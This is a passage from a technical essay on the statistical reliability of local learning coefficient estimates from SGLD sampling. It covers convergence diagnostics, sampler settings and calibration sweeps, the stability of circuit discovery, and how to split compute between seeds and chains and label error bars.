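If all the half-chains have the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1, and a common rule is to require a value below 1.01. Because each chain is split in half, a steady rise increases $\hat R$ even when all the chains rise together.

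R-hat works best when the chains start from widely scattered points, because agreement is then evidence that they no longer depend on where they started. LLC chains all start from the same checkpoint, so chains that don't move get a perfect R-hat, as do chains that have all explored the same small part of the neighbourhood. The starting points can't be scattered widely, because the LLC describes the neighbourhood of one particular checkpoint.

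Batch noise also makes R-hat less sensitive, because it inflates $W$. Suppose the loss has a batch noise of 0.1 and the second half of every chain averages 0.02 higher than the first half. With four chains, $\hat R$ is about 1.006, which passes. Yet the LLC from the second halves is higher than the LLC from the first halves by 0.6 if $n\beta = 30$, and by 174 if $n\beta = 8{,}700$.

Lau and colleagues recommend another check, which detects numerical error from steps that are too large. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes a step much as SGLD does, but with the full gradient, and then accepts it with probability

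$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{\pi(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the density the sampler should follow, and $q(w'\mid w)$ is the density of proposing a move from $w$ to $w'$. With very small steps the ratio is close to 1, and numerical error lowers the acceptance rate. Lau and colleagues compute this rate without rejecting any steps, and they suggest computing it for perhaps one step in twenty to save time. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

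Their written advice for getting there is backwards. They recommend increasing the step size when the rate is too low, although their own explanation implies that a low rate calls for smaller steps. The $\epsilon$ in their formula for $q$ also corresponds to half the $\epsilon$ in the SGLD update, so code for the check needs to convert between them.

A high acceptance rate does not show that burn-in has finished, because a chain that barely moves also has a rate close to 1. Lau and colleagues also ran MALA itself on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons and compared its LLC estimates with those from SGLD. The estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so SGLD's small batches and lack of a rejection step did little harm in that network.

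### What the devinterp library reports

Many researchers estimate the LLC with *DevInterp*, a Python library from Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory. Version 2.0 (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) returns the mean LLC, each chain's LLC, and each chain's loss at every step, including burn-in. Its introductory example uses 4 chains of 200 draws. The library also stores the loss for each token, so researchers can rerun an analysis without sampling again.

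Version 1 instead used add-ons that computed statistics during sampling. Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package* documents add-ons for the percentage of steps below the starting loss, the MALA acceptance rate, and the sizes of the weights, gradients and noise. The default was 10 chains of 100 draws with no burn-in, so anyone reproducing an older result should check whether its author changed the default. By default, version 1 also estimated the starting loss from only as many batches as there were chains. All the chains shared any error in that value, so the error would not show up in the spread between them.

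Version 2.0 replaces the add-ons. Neither the version 1 documentation nor the version 2.0 project description lists a function for R-hat or effective sample size, but a researcher can compute either from the loss traces in a few lines of code. Version 2.0 is designed for language models that predict the next token, so a modular-addition network with a single answer may require a custom loss or a call to the lower-level sampling function.

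### Should one discard bad chains?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues used a fixed rule to discard escaping chains. For each arrangement of the weights, they ran 10 chains of 10,000 steps and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They set the step size by hand for groups of arrangements with similar loss, so that most chains in each group were kept.

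Chen and colleagues could not hand-pick step sizes along a training run, because they did not know in advance which arrangement the model would visit. They instead used a step size of 0.001 throughout, 20 to 2,000 times larger than the hand-picked ones, and chains of only 500 steps. Some of the estimates were negative, but they argue that the order was still right, with more degenerate arrangements getting lower values.

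A rule like this is better than judging each trace by eye, but it does not remove every escaped chain. For example, the chain that slips from the pentagon to its variant and gives an estimate of 4.4 would pass. Under the power law for the volume, its excess loss follows a gamma distribution, and only about 4% of its samples would fall below the starting loss.

Discarding chains can also bias the estimate, because the chains that fail are not a random selection. Removing chains that fell to a lower loss takes out low values and raises the average, while removing chains that diverged lowers it. Suppose the estimates from healthy chains are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and a discard rule removes the lowest 20%. The average of the rest is then too high by $0.35s$. If 8 of 10 chains survive, this bias is as large as the standard error expected from 8 chains. The standard deviation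 of the surviving estimates is also about a quarter smaller than $s$, so they look more consistent than they should.

Discarding failed chains matters most when the failure rate changes during training. Chains may escape more often just before a transition, when a region of lower loss is close by. Discarding them would then raise the LLC estimates at those checkpoints but not at others, which could create a peak in the curve where the researcher expects one.

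Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their image-classifier experiments. They say these estimates were too rare to change the curves and only widened the error bars. Other researchers could check whether this holds for their own results by plotting the curve with and without the discarded chains, along with the number discarded at each checkpoint. If many chains fail at one checkpoint, lowering the step size and rerunning the whole curve is better than discarding them.

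### Tests against known answers

For most networks, nobody knows the true LLC. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between, are an exception, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on these networks.

To test plain SGLD, Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with random depths and widths, and reduced the rank of roughly half the weight matrices. For larger networks they had to cut the step size from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-8}$ and lengthen the chains from 10,000 to 50,000 steps. The good agreement held across the whole size range, whether the chains started from the exact solution or from weights found by training.

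Some runs diverged and are missing from the results. Partly for this reason, and partly because computing power was limited, the smallest class has 99 completed experiments and the largest has 54. The test also differs from the theory in a smaller way. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the chains start from one solution chosen at random. Lau and colleagues do not expect this to make much difference, but they say they are not certain.

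In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) turned the test into a benchmark for comparing samplers. They explain that the usual proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with $M$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2M$, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast for the proofs to apply. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the sampler works on these networks.

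The benchmark has four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 100 random networks in each. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers at a range of step sizes. Each run was a single chain of 50,000 steps with 90% burn-in, on a million training examples. They measured the relative error, $(\hat\lambda-\lambda)/\lambda$, and how often the sampler ranked two networks correctly.

They plot the errors against step size and give no overall figure. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those same step sizes. The best results came from two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, one based on the RMSProp optimiser and the other on Adam. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had less scatter for the same average error, and ordered the networks correctly more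 often.

RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each weight's step size by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Steep directions then get small steps and flat ones get large steps, which eases the conflict in the one-weight table. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version to the Adam version because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its traces show big spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude. The Adam version gets worse gradually, and its traces still look normal.

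*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* also found RMSProp-SGLD better than plain SGLD in deep linear networks, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a sampler of this kind for its LLC estimates. The case for RMSProp-SGLD is weaker in small interpretability studies, because its advantage was less clear in the benchmark's smallest class, and a modular-addition network may be even smaller. The benchmark also ran only one chain per network, so its scatter mixes sampling noise with real differences between networks. Some of the scatter may also come from the starting loss, which each run measured on a single batch.

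For a training curve, ranking the estimates correctly can matter more than getting their exact values right. In the benchmark, the two adaptive samplers began to rank networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so a curve may have roughly the right shape even if its height is wrong. However, the benchmark's chains all started from known solutions, so this may not hold for chains started from the middle of training.

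### Precision and accuracy

Chen and colleagues derived the true LLC for three arrangements in the toy model of superposition, so readers can compare their estimates with the true values as well as with the spread between chains.

| Arrangement | True LLC | Estimate | Standard deviation between chains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 | +10% |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 | +17% |
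| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 | +6% |

If all ten chains survived in each case, the standard errors are about 0.27, 0.40 and 0.19, and the estimates are between 2.6 and 3.5 standard errors too high. An error bar based on the chains would exclude the true value in all three cases. The last two arrangements have the same true LLC, but one would look simpler than the other in a plot of the estimates.

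The chains agree with each other better than with the theory because they start from the same weights, use the same training data and settings, and subtract the same starting loss. An error in any of these shifts all the chains together. In the one-weight example with $a = 0.5$, the finite step size makes the estimate 33% too high on average. Running a thousand chains would make the error bar very narrow without reducing this bias.

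Even perfect sampling would leave some error, because the training data are themselves a random sample. Only new training data would reveal this error. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that bounds it when the model can represent the data exactly. At the standard temperature, the leading term of the variance is at most $\lambda/(2\log n)$. For an LLC of 8.5 and 5,000 examples, this gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.7, which is larger than the standard errors above.

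### Choosing the number of chains

With few chains, the estimate of their spread is unreliable, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend more than two standard errors either side of the mean. The table shows this margin as a multiple of the standard deviation between chains, assuming the chains' estimates are roughly normally distributed.

| Chains | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±9.0 |
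| 3 | ±2.5 |
| 4 | ±1.6 |
| 8 | ±0.84 |
| 10 | ±0.72 |
| 16 | ±0.53 |
| 20 | ±0.47 |

Going from two chains to four helps a great deal, but adding more after about ten brings only slow improvement. Published choices mostly fall in this range. Cullen and colleagues call 4 or 8 typical, though their 100-seed plot uses 3. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses 16 for one of its models, and Lau and colleagues use 4 for a digit classifier and 20 for a small language model.

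More chains cannot make up for chains that are too short. Every chain has its own burn-in, so if 200 steps are not enough to reach the plateau, 20 chains of 200 steps will all give an estimate that is too low. The chains should be made long enough for the traces to level off before more are added.

How many to add depends on the claim. To detect a change of size $\Delta$ between two checkpoints, a reasonable aim is for $\Delta$ to be at least three times the standard error of the difference. If each chain has standard deviation $s$, this requires

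$$C \ge \frac{18\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

chains per checkpoint. From the pentagon to the hexagon, the true LLC rises by 1.5, and the chains of Chen and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.73 on average. Five chains would be enough, provided that each has 10,000 steps as theirs did. To detect a change half as large, one would need about 17.

A correlation over a whole run needs fewer chains, because it draws on all the checkpoints at once. Independent sampling noise does weaken it. If the true LLC varies across checkpoints with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation with another curve shrinks on average by a factor of roughly

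$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/(C\sigma^2)}}.$$

When $s$ and $\sigma$ are equal, using one chain per checkpoint would reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to about 0.64. Four chains would give 0.80 and ten would give 0.86. Beyond about four chains, extra computing time may be better used on new seeds.

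## How much do the sampler's settings change the curve?

Flat loss traces suggest that the chains have settled, but the level at which they settle depends on the sampler settings. Two researchers using different settings can get flat traces from the same checkpoints and still produce LLC curves with different heights, or even shapes.

Extending the earlier one-weight example to many weights shows why. If weight $i$ has curvature $h_i$, the steps are small and the chains are long, the estimate averages

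$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction adds its full 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above $\gamma/n\beta$, and almost nothing if it is far below. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions with curvature above this cut-off, which depends on the researcher's choice of settings.

### What each setting does

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. The estimate is too low when the steps are too small and too high when they are too large. Between these extremes, there is often a range where the step size hardly affects the estimate, and researchers run a calibration sweep to find it.

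The localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps the chain near the checkpoint. If $\gamma$ is too weak, the chain may wander to another solution, and if it is too strong, the estimate undercounts flat directions, which can change the order of two checkpoints as well as their values. Suppose model A has 10 directions with curvature 10, model B has 30 directions with curvature 0.1, and $n\beta = 30$. The true LLCs are 5 and 15. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimates are 5.0 and 11.3, in the right order. With $\gamma = 10$, they are 4.8 and 3.5, so B looks simpler than A. Both values are within the range of 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend.

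Cullen and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between $\gamma$ and the estimated LLC at several step sizes. This is somewhat reassuring, because if changing $\gamma$ rescaled the estimates at every checkpoint by the same factor, the shape of the curve would not change. But they measured the relationship only at the end of training, so their result does not show whether estimates at earlier checkpoints would scale in the same way.

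The inverse temperature, through $n\beta$, sets how small a rise in the loss can noticeably affect the sampler. Take a single weight with loss $L = 0.01w^2 + w^4$. Very close to zero the quadratic term dominates, so the true LLC is 1/2. Further out the loss looks like $w^4$, whose LLC is 1/4. Without localisation, the estimate averages 0.26 at $n\beta = 30$, close to the value for a pure $w^4$. It rises to 0.36 at $n\beta = 8{,}700$ and 0.49 at $n\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$.

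Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial". They split the patterns in a language model's training data into strong and weak ones, and prove that under certain conditions, removing the weak patterns changes the LLC estimate by at most an amount that grows with $n\beta$. So when the model is learning a weak pattern, its LLC curve could show a bump at one temperature and not at another, without either curve being a sampling mistake.

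Their theorem requires, among other conditions, that every curvature stay below $\gamma/n\beta$, which is demanding. For Pythia-6.9B they use $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, so the limit is 30. They cite an estimated maximum curvature of 150 for a much smaller image classifier. In the formula above, a direction with curvature below that limit adds less than half of its true contribution. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of resolution better than it supports the accuracy of any particular estimate.

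The theoretically recommended value is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but Chen and Murfet say that other values are often more convenient because the sampler behaves better. A larger $n\beta$ makes the loss effectively steeper in every direction, so multiplying $n\beta$ by ten usually requires dividing the step size by ten and running longer chains.

Batch size matters because small batches give noisy gradients, and this noise adds to the noise that the sampler injects on purpose. If the gradient for one weight has standard deviation $s$ across training examples and each batch has $m$ examples, the estimate rises by a factor of

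$$1+\frac{\epsilon\,(n\beta)^2 s^2}{4m}.$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, $m = 64$ and $s = 1$, the estimate is 30% too high at $n\beta = 8{,}700$, but the error is negligible at $n\beta = 30$. Gradients usually vary less between examples as the model fits its training data, so batches that are too small can add a falling trend to an LLC curve. The only drawback of larger batches is that they take more computing time. Small batches did little harm in Lau and colleagues' test, but that was a favourable case, because the network fitted its training data exactly and every example had a zero gradient at the starting point.

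A chain that is too short gives an estimate that is too low. Making it longer is normally harmless, but when $\gamma$ is very small, almost nothing stops the weights from drifting outwards in flat directions. As the chain gets longer, flatter and flatter directions affect the estimate. Chain length then limits the drift, as $\gamma$ normally would, and so changes what the estimate measures.

### A calibration sweep

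Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete account of how they chose their settings in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 input-output pairs, where each sequence follows a hidden linear rule from a fixed list. The model memorises the rules when the list is short, and learns ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules, when the list is long. With lists of intermediate length, it first approaches ridge regression and then shifts to memorising.

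Their explanation is that training favours a simple solution at first and a more accurate but more complex one later. This requires the memorising solution to have a higher LLC than ridge regression for lists of intermediate length. To test this, they had to compare LLC estimates from many models, so they wanted one set of settings that worked for every model.

They took a small subset of training runs and checkpoints and estimated the LLC for a grid of step sizes and values of $n\beta$, using chains with 500 steps of burn-in and 1,000 draws. For each value of $n\beta$, they plotted the estimate against the step size. The estimate stops depending on the step size at what they call the "elbow", where the curve flattens. They chose the largest $n\beta$ that still had a flat range, to get as close as possible to the theoretically recommended value. Within that range they chose the largest step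 size, because larger steps allow shorter chains.

| Setting | Value adopted |
|---|---|
| Chains | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000, with the first 2,500 discarded |
| $n\beta$ | 30 |
| Step size $\epsilon$ | 0.00005 |
| Localisation $\gamma$ | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 1,024 |

Some chains in the grid diverged. Carroll and colleagues marked them with open circles along the top edge of each plot, so readers can see where the usable range ends. This is better than leaving them out, because a blank space could also mean that nobody tried those settings.

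A flat range shows that the step size is not distorting the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate equals the LLC. The adopted $n\beta$ of 30 is also far below the theoretical value of $n/\log n$. If $n$ is the 153.6 million training sequences, the theoretical value is about 8 million, roughly 270,000 times larger.

The grid did not include $\gamma$, but the adopted value is so small that it probably had little effect. In the quadratic example, a pull of this strength takes about two million steps to act, and the chains have 4,000. Chain length instead limits how much low-curvature directions contribute. By the end of burn-in, a direction with curvature 1 is 98% of the way to its plateau, compared with 31% for curvature 0.1 and 4% for curvature 0.01. Much longer chains might therefore have given higher estimates.

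Carroll and colleagues checked the final chains for drift by comparing the mean of the first 10% of the trace after burn-in with the mean of the last 50%. The difference was below 1% of the overall mean at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The Geweke diagnostic, which compares the same two stretches but scales the difference by its expected random error, indicated that most chains were far from converged. Carroll and colleagues disregarded it as too sensitive to tiny trends. They may be right, but flat directions that have not reached their plateau would also produce a slow drift.

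Anyone copying the percentage check should apply it to the excess loss (the average sampled loss minus the checkpoint's loss), because the LLC estimate is proportional to it. If the checkpoint's loss is 0.4 and the sampled loss averages 0.5, a 1% drift in the sampled loss changes the LLC estimate by 5%.

The least converged chains started from the final checkpoints of models trained on short lists, the models Carroll and colleagues use to estimate the complexity of memorising. If the chains' traces were still rising, these estimates are too low, which would exaggerate the increase in LLC from short lists to longer ones. They call their settings a compromise, accepted so that they could compare all the models fairly.

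*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* starts from one stable combination of settings and varies one setting at a time over a wide range. This isolates the effect of each setting, but misses changes that only work together, such as a larger $n\beta$ with a smaller step size. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* sweeps the step size, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ together at several checkpoints, and increases the batch size and the number of steps if no combination works. It says that the robustness of this procedure still needs study.

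Timaeus' *devinterp package* includes a tool for sweeping the step size and $\beta$. By default, it combines 8 step sizes, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, with 8 values of $\beta$, giving 64 estimates per checkpoint.

### One group of settings for the whole curve

Settings that suit a late checkpoint may fail at an early one. Suppose a model has 20 weights, all with curvature 1 early in training and curvature 100 later. The true LLC is 10 at both times. The table shows the LLC estimates that chains with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws would give on average, with $n\beta = 30$ and negligible $\gamma$.

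| Step size | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10.1 | 40 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 10.8 | diverges |

Someone who calibrated only on the late checkpoint might choose $10^{-5}$, and the LLC would then appear to quadruple during training. Even at $10^{-4}$, where both estimates are close to the truth, the LLC falsely appears to rise by 16%. If curvature fell during training, the false trend would be downward.

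The remedy is to choose a step size small enough for the steepest checkpoint and then make the chains long enough for the flattest. With a step size of $10^{-5}$ and 20,000 steps of burn-in, the estimates in this example would be 10.0 and 10.1. A sampler that adapts the step size for each weight, like the two that did best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, may not need such long chains.

Acceptance rates also varied widely when Lau and colleagues used the same settings for many deep linear networks of similar size. They attribute this partly to differences in local geometry between models and between regions of weight space. Early checkpoints also tend to be further from a minimum, so their chains are more likely to drift downhill and may need a stronger pull back toward the checkpoint.

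Tuning the sampler separately at each checkpoint can create a false trend. Suppose model B from the earlier example does not change over some stretch of training, but the researcher raises $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 at a few checkpoints in the middle because chains were escaping there. The estimate at those checkpoints drops from 11.3 to 3.5, and this dip comes entirely from the settings. If chains escape more often near a transition, the dip will fall where the researcher hopes to see one.

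Changing the step size is less risky than changing $\gamma$ or $n\beta$, provided the step size used at each checkpoint stays within that checkpoint's flat range. A researcher who has to change it partway along a curve can estimate several checkpoints with both values and show that the results agree.

The same caution applies to comparing the heights of curves from different experiments. Across experiments, Lakkapragada used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, $\gamma$ of 1 or 5, and 400 to 2,000 steps, so an LLC of 20 in one may not mean the same as an LLC of 20 in another.

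### What should survive a sweep

Most claims about training curves don't depend on the absolute height of the LLC curve, so the height can change with the sampler's settings. If the claim is that the LLC peaks when the model begins to generalise, the peak should stay in the same place, apart from small shifts due to sampling noise. If the claim is that the LLC falls as the test loss falls, the two should stay positively associated, although the strength of the association may vary. Checkpoints should also keep the same order by LLC wherever their estimates differ by clearly more than the sampling error.

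A high correlation between two LLC curves from the same run but with different sampler settings is weak evidence that they have the same shape, because a shared trend alone would produce it. The locations of peaks and the changes between checkpoints are more informative, especially around the event of interest. The rule for locating peaks should be the same for every curve.

Sometimes the order depends on $\gamma$ or $n\beta$, as with models A and B. If the loss traces are healthy in both cases, neither result is simply wrong, but the researcher can only claim that the curves are aligned at a particular resolution, and has to say which one. If the association disappears when the step size changes within the flat range, noise or a mistake is the more likely explanation, because the step size is only a numerical detail.

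To report the association properly, the researcher first uses only the LLC chains to decide which settings are acceptable. The criteria might be that no chain diverges, the drift is below 2%, and halving the step size changes the estimates by less than the sampling error. The researcher then calculates the association for every acceptable combination of settings and every seed, and reports all the results.

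Suppose 24 of 64 combinations of settings pass. The report might give a median correlation of 0.6 and a range from 0.35 to 0.75, and add that the peak moved by more than one checkpoint in 2 of the 24. A grid coloured by correlation, with the rejected combinations marked, would show whether the weak results cluster in one corner. The 24 results all come from the same trained models, so they do not count as 24 replications. For a significance test, the researcher should name one combination in advance and use the others to check robustness.

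*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* has a figure of this kind, which lets a reader judge how much the choice of settings mattered.

### Choosing settings without seeing the second curve

Choosing the sampler settings that give the best match exaggerates the match. If the correlations from 20 acceptable combinations of settings differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.19 above their average. A researcher who already knows the shape of the test-loss curve and adjusts the settings until the LLC curve "looks right" also exaggerates the match, even without computing any correlations.

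Researchers should therefore fix the settings before comparing the two curves. The sweep by Carroll and colleagues partly meets this standard, because their written criteria concern only how the chains behave, not whether the LLC supports their explanation. However, they calibrated on some of the runs they later analysed.

Using separate seeds for calibration is safer. A study with twelve seeds could use two to choose the settings and the other ten to test the association. The calibration should cover early, middle and late checkpoints from both runs, so that the chosen settings work throughout training. With the default 64 combinations, three checkpoints and two seeds, the sweep requires 384 estimates. If the chains are equally long, this takes about as much compute as four LLC curves of 100 checkpoints each.

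*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* ran a preliminary sweep on deep linear networks, whose true LLC is known, and selected ranges of sampler settings that gave accurate estimates. Settings can be chosen this way without looking at a second curve. But settings that suit one kind of network may not suit another, so researchers still have to check the loss traces in the network they are studying.

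If the chosen settings fail on a test seed, the researcher can choose new ones using only the loss traces and rerun every seed. The write-up should report the change and the original result, if there is one.

### The same problem in circuit discovery

Researchers who look for circuits face a similar problem. A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, usually described as a set of connections, or edges, between components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the discovered circuit depends on the prompts and the method's settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard language tasks.

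To see the effect of the prompts, one circuit-discovery study resampled its original dataset with replacement 100 times and reran the whole discovery procedure each time. It compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts gave 0.799, and generating new datasets gave 0.790.

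Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combines scores across prompts and what it substitutes for a component's normal activity, for one Llama model on a task about comparing years. The new circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit from their set of configurations. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so an index of 0.086 means they shared 3. On another task, the lowest index was 0.071, which means the circuits shared a single edge.

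Part of this difference comes from circuit size. A circuit of 10 edges cannot have an index above 0.36 with one of 28, even if the larger contains the smaller. Although the two circuits for comparing years had very different sets of edges, they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%.

Méloux and colleagues also varied how much noise their method adds to the input to disrupt the model. They point out that changing the noise level changes what the method measures, because components that matter for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one. Likewise, LLC estimates made at different inverse temperatures may measure different things.

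They recommend that researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index and the variability of the circuit's error over at least 100 resampled datasets. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, test other reasonable ones, and disclose any result that appears only under specific settings. They tentatively suggest requiring a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable, though their own average was 0.561.

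The advice about reporting applies directly to LLC curves, but the 0.8 threshold does not. Even among circuits, the threshold is much stricter for small ones. Replacing one edge in a 6-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.71, while replacing three edges in a 28-edge circuit lowers it only to 0.81.

Low overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but those found with one group of words generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.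 For an LLC curve, the equivalent is to measure how stable the feature behind the claim is, such as the date of a peak, because the curve's height can vary a great deal without changing that date.

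## How many seeds are needed, and what should the error bars show?

Once a researcher has fixed the sampler settings, the main remaining source of randomness is which model she happened to train. She can measure its effect only by training more models.

### The training run is the unit of replication

A replicate is a fresh repetition of the whole process that a claim is about. "The LLC peaks when modular-addition models begin to generalise" is a claim about training runs, so each replicate is a training run. Adding checkpoints or chains makes the measurements of one run more precise but doesn't show what another run would do. A swap test also needs at least two runs, because it pairs the LLC curve from one run with the test-loss curve from another.

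Even careful researchers sometimes measure variation across checkpoints when they should measure it across runs. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. In most settings they trained one model of each kind. They compared the two at six checkpoints from the second half of training, and called a gain "stable" if its average was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints.

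Suppose the warm-up has no effect, but the model that received it is one point more accurate by luck. If its lead lasts, the difference is about one point at all six checkpoints, so the standard deviation is small and the rule counts the gain as stable. The rule can show that a difference persists within one pair of runs, but not that it would appear in a new pair.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used ten seeds at each of five model sizes in *PolyPythias*, but one of their tests has a similar problem. They measured how well a simple classifier could read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activations, then correlated the resulting trajectories between model sizes. The average correlations for three measures were 0.94 to 0.99, all with p-values below 0.001. P-values this small depend on treating every checkpoint on every task as a separate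 observation. All the models were learning from the same kind of text, so their trajectories would probably have risen together anyway.

### Seeds and chains in one formula

Suppose the researcher wants the average LLC of a certain kind of model at step 20,000. She trains $S$ seeds and runs $C$ chains on each. Seed $i$ has a true LLC that differs from the overall average $\mu$ by $a_i$, and chain $j$ on that seed adds a sampling error $e_{ij}$. The mean of all her estimates is

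$$\mu + \frac{1}{S}\sum_i a_i + \frac{1}{SC}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}.$$

The first sum has only $S$ terms, no matter how many chains she runs. If all the terms are independent, their variances add, so

$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{chain}}^2}{SC}.$$

Running more chains per seed reduces only the second part. The table shows the results for a standard deviation of 4 between seeds and 6 between chains, if she can run at most 40 chains in total.

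| Seeds | Chains per seed | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.3 |

If she trains one model and computes the error bar from its 40 chains, she gets $6/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.95, but the true standard error is more than four times as large. If she trains five models but treats all 40 chains as independent, the error bar is still too small, at about 1.1 instead of 2.0.

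The remedy is to average the chains within each seed first, and then treat the $S$ averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{S}$ is the right standard error, and it includes both kinds of noise without any further calculation. (It still leaves out errors that all the seeds share, such as a bias from the sampler settings.)

With four chains per seed, the seed averages in this example have a variance of $16 + 36/4 = 25$. To find how much the models themselves differ, she would subtract the 9 that comes from the chains. With few seeds, the result may be negative, which means the data are too noisy to separate the two sources.

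The best number of chains per seed depends on what training and sampling cost. Let $T$ be the cost of training one model and $K$ the cost of one chain. A budget $B$ then pays for $S = B/(T+CK)$ seeds, and substituting this into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 T + \sigma_{\text{chain}}^2 K + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 K\,C + \frac{\sigma_{\text{chain}}^2 T}{C}\right].$$

Only the last two terms depend on $C$. One rises with $C$ and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

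$$C = \sqrt{\frac{T}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{chain}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}}.$$

If training one model takes as much compute as running 16 chains, the example gives $C = 4 \times 1.5 = 6$. Using 3 or 12 chains instead would raise the variance by only about 10%, so rough estimates of the compute are good enough.

For a whole LLC curve, $K$ is the compute needed to run one chain at every checkpoint, which is often more than training takes. For example, a small model might train for 20,000 steps and have 100 checkpoints. Running one chain of 1,000 steps at each checkpoint would then take 100,000 steps. If every step takes the same compute, $T/K$ is 0.2 and the best $C$ is about 0.7, so the most efficient design would run a single chain per checkpoint and use the remaining compute for new seeds.

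Running more than one chain per seed lets the researcher check the sampling by comparing chains. It also reduces chain noise, which weakens the correlation between two curves by a similar amount in every seed, so averaging over seeds does not remove the bias. A reasonable compromise is to run many chains on the seeds used for calibration and two to four on the rest.

### What the error bar means

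Suppose a researcher runs four chains for each of ten seeds and gets an average LLC of 50, and the standard deviation of the ten seed averages is 5. The researcher could draw any of the following error bars around the 50.

| Bar | Half-width | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | How much runs differ from one another |
| Standard error | 1.6 | How far the average of ten runs typically falls from the true average |
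| 95% confidence interval | 3.6 | A range that contains the true average in 95% of such studies |
| 95% prediction interval | 11.9 | A range that should contain the next run |

The last two rows assume that the seed averages are roughly normally distributed. With more seeds, the standard error and the width of the confidence interval shrink towards zero, but the standard deviation approaches its true value. If a caption reads only "error bars over ten seeds", readers have to guess which measure the bars show, and the possible widths differ by a factor of several.

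Published plots differ in what their error bars show and how clearly they are labelled. Van der Wal and colleagues show the median and interquartile range (the middle half of the runs) for accuracy and the mean and standard deviation for the linguistic measures, and label both. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) shades "1σ confidence intervals", which could mean a standard deviation or a standard error. One standard error either side of the mean of five seeds would contain the true average only about 63% of the time.

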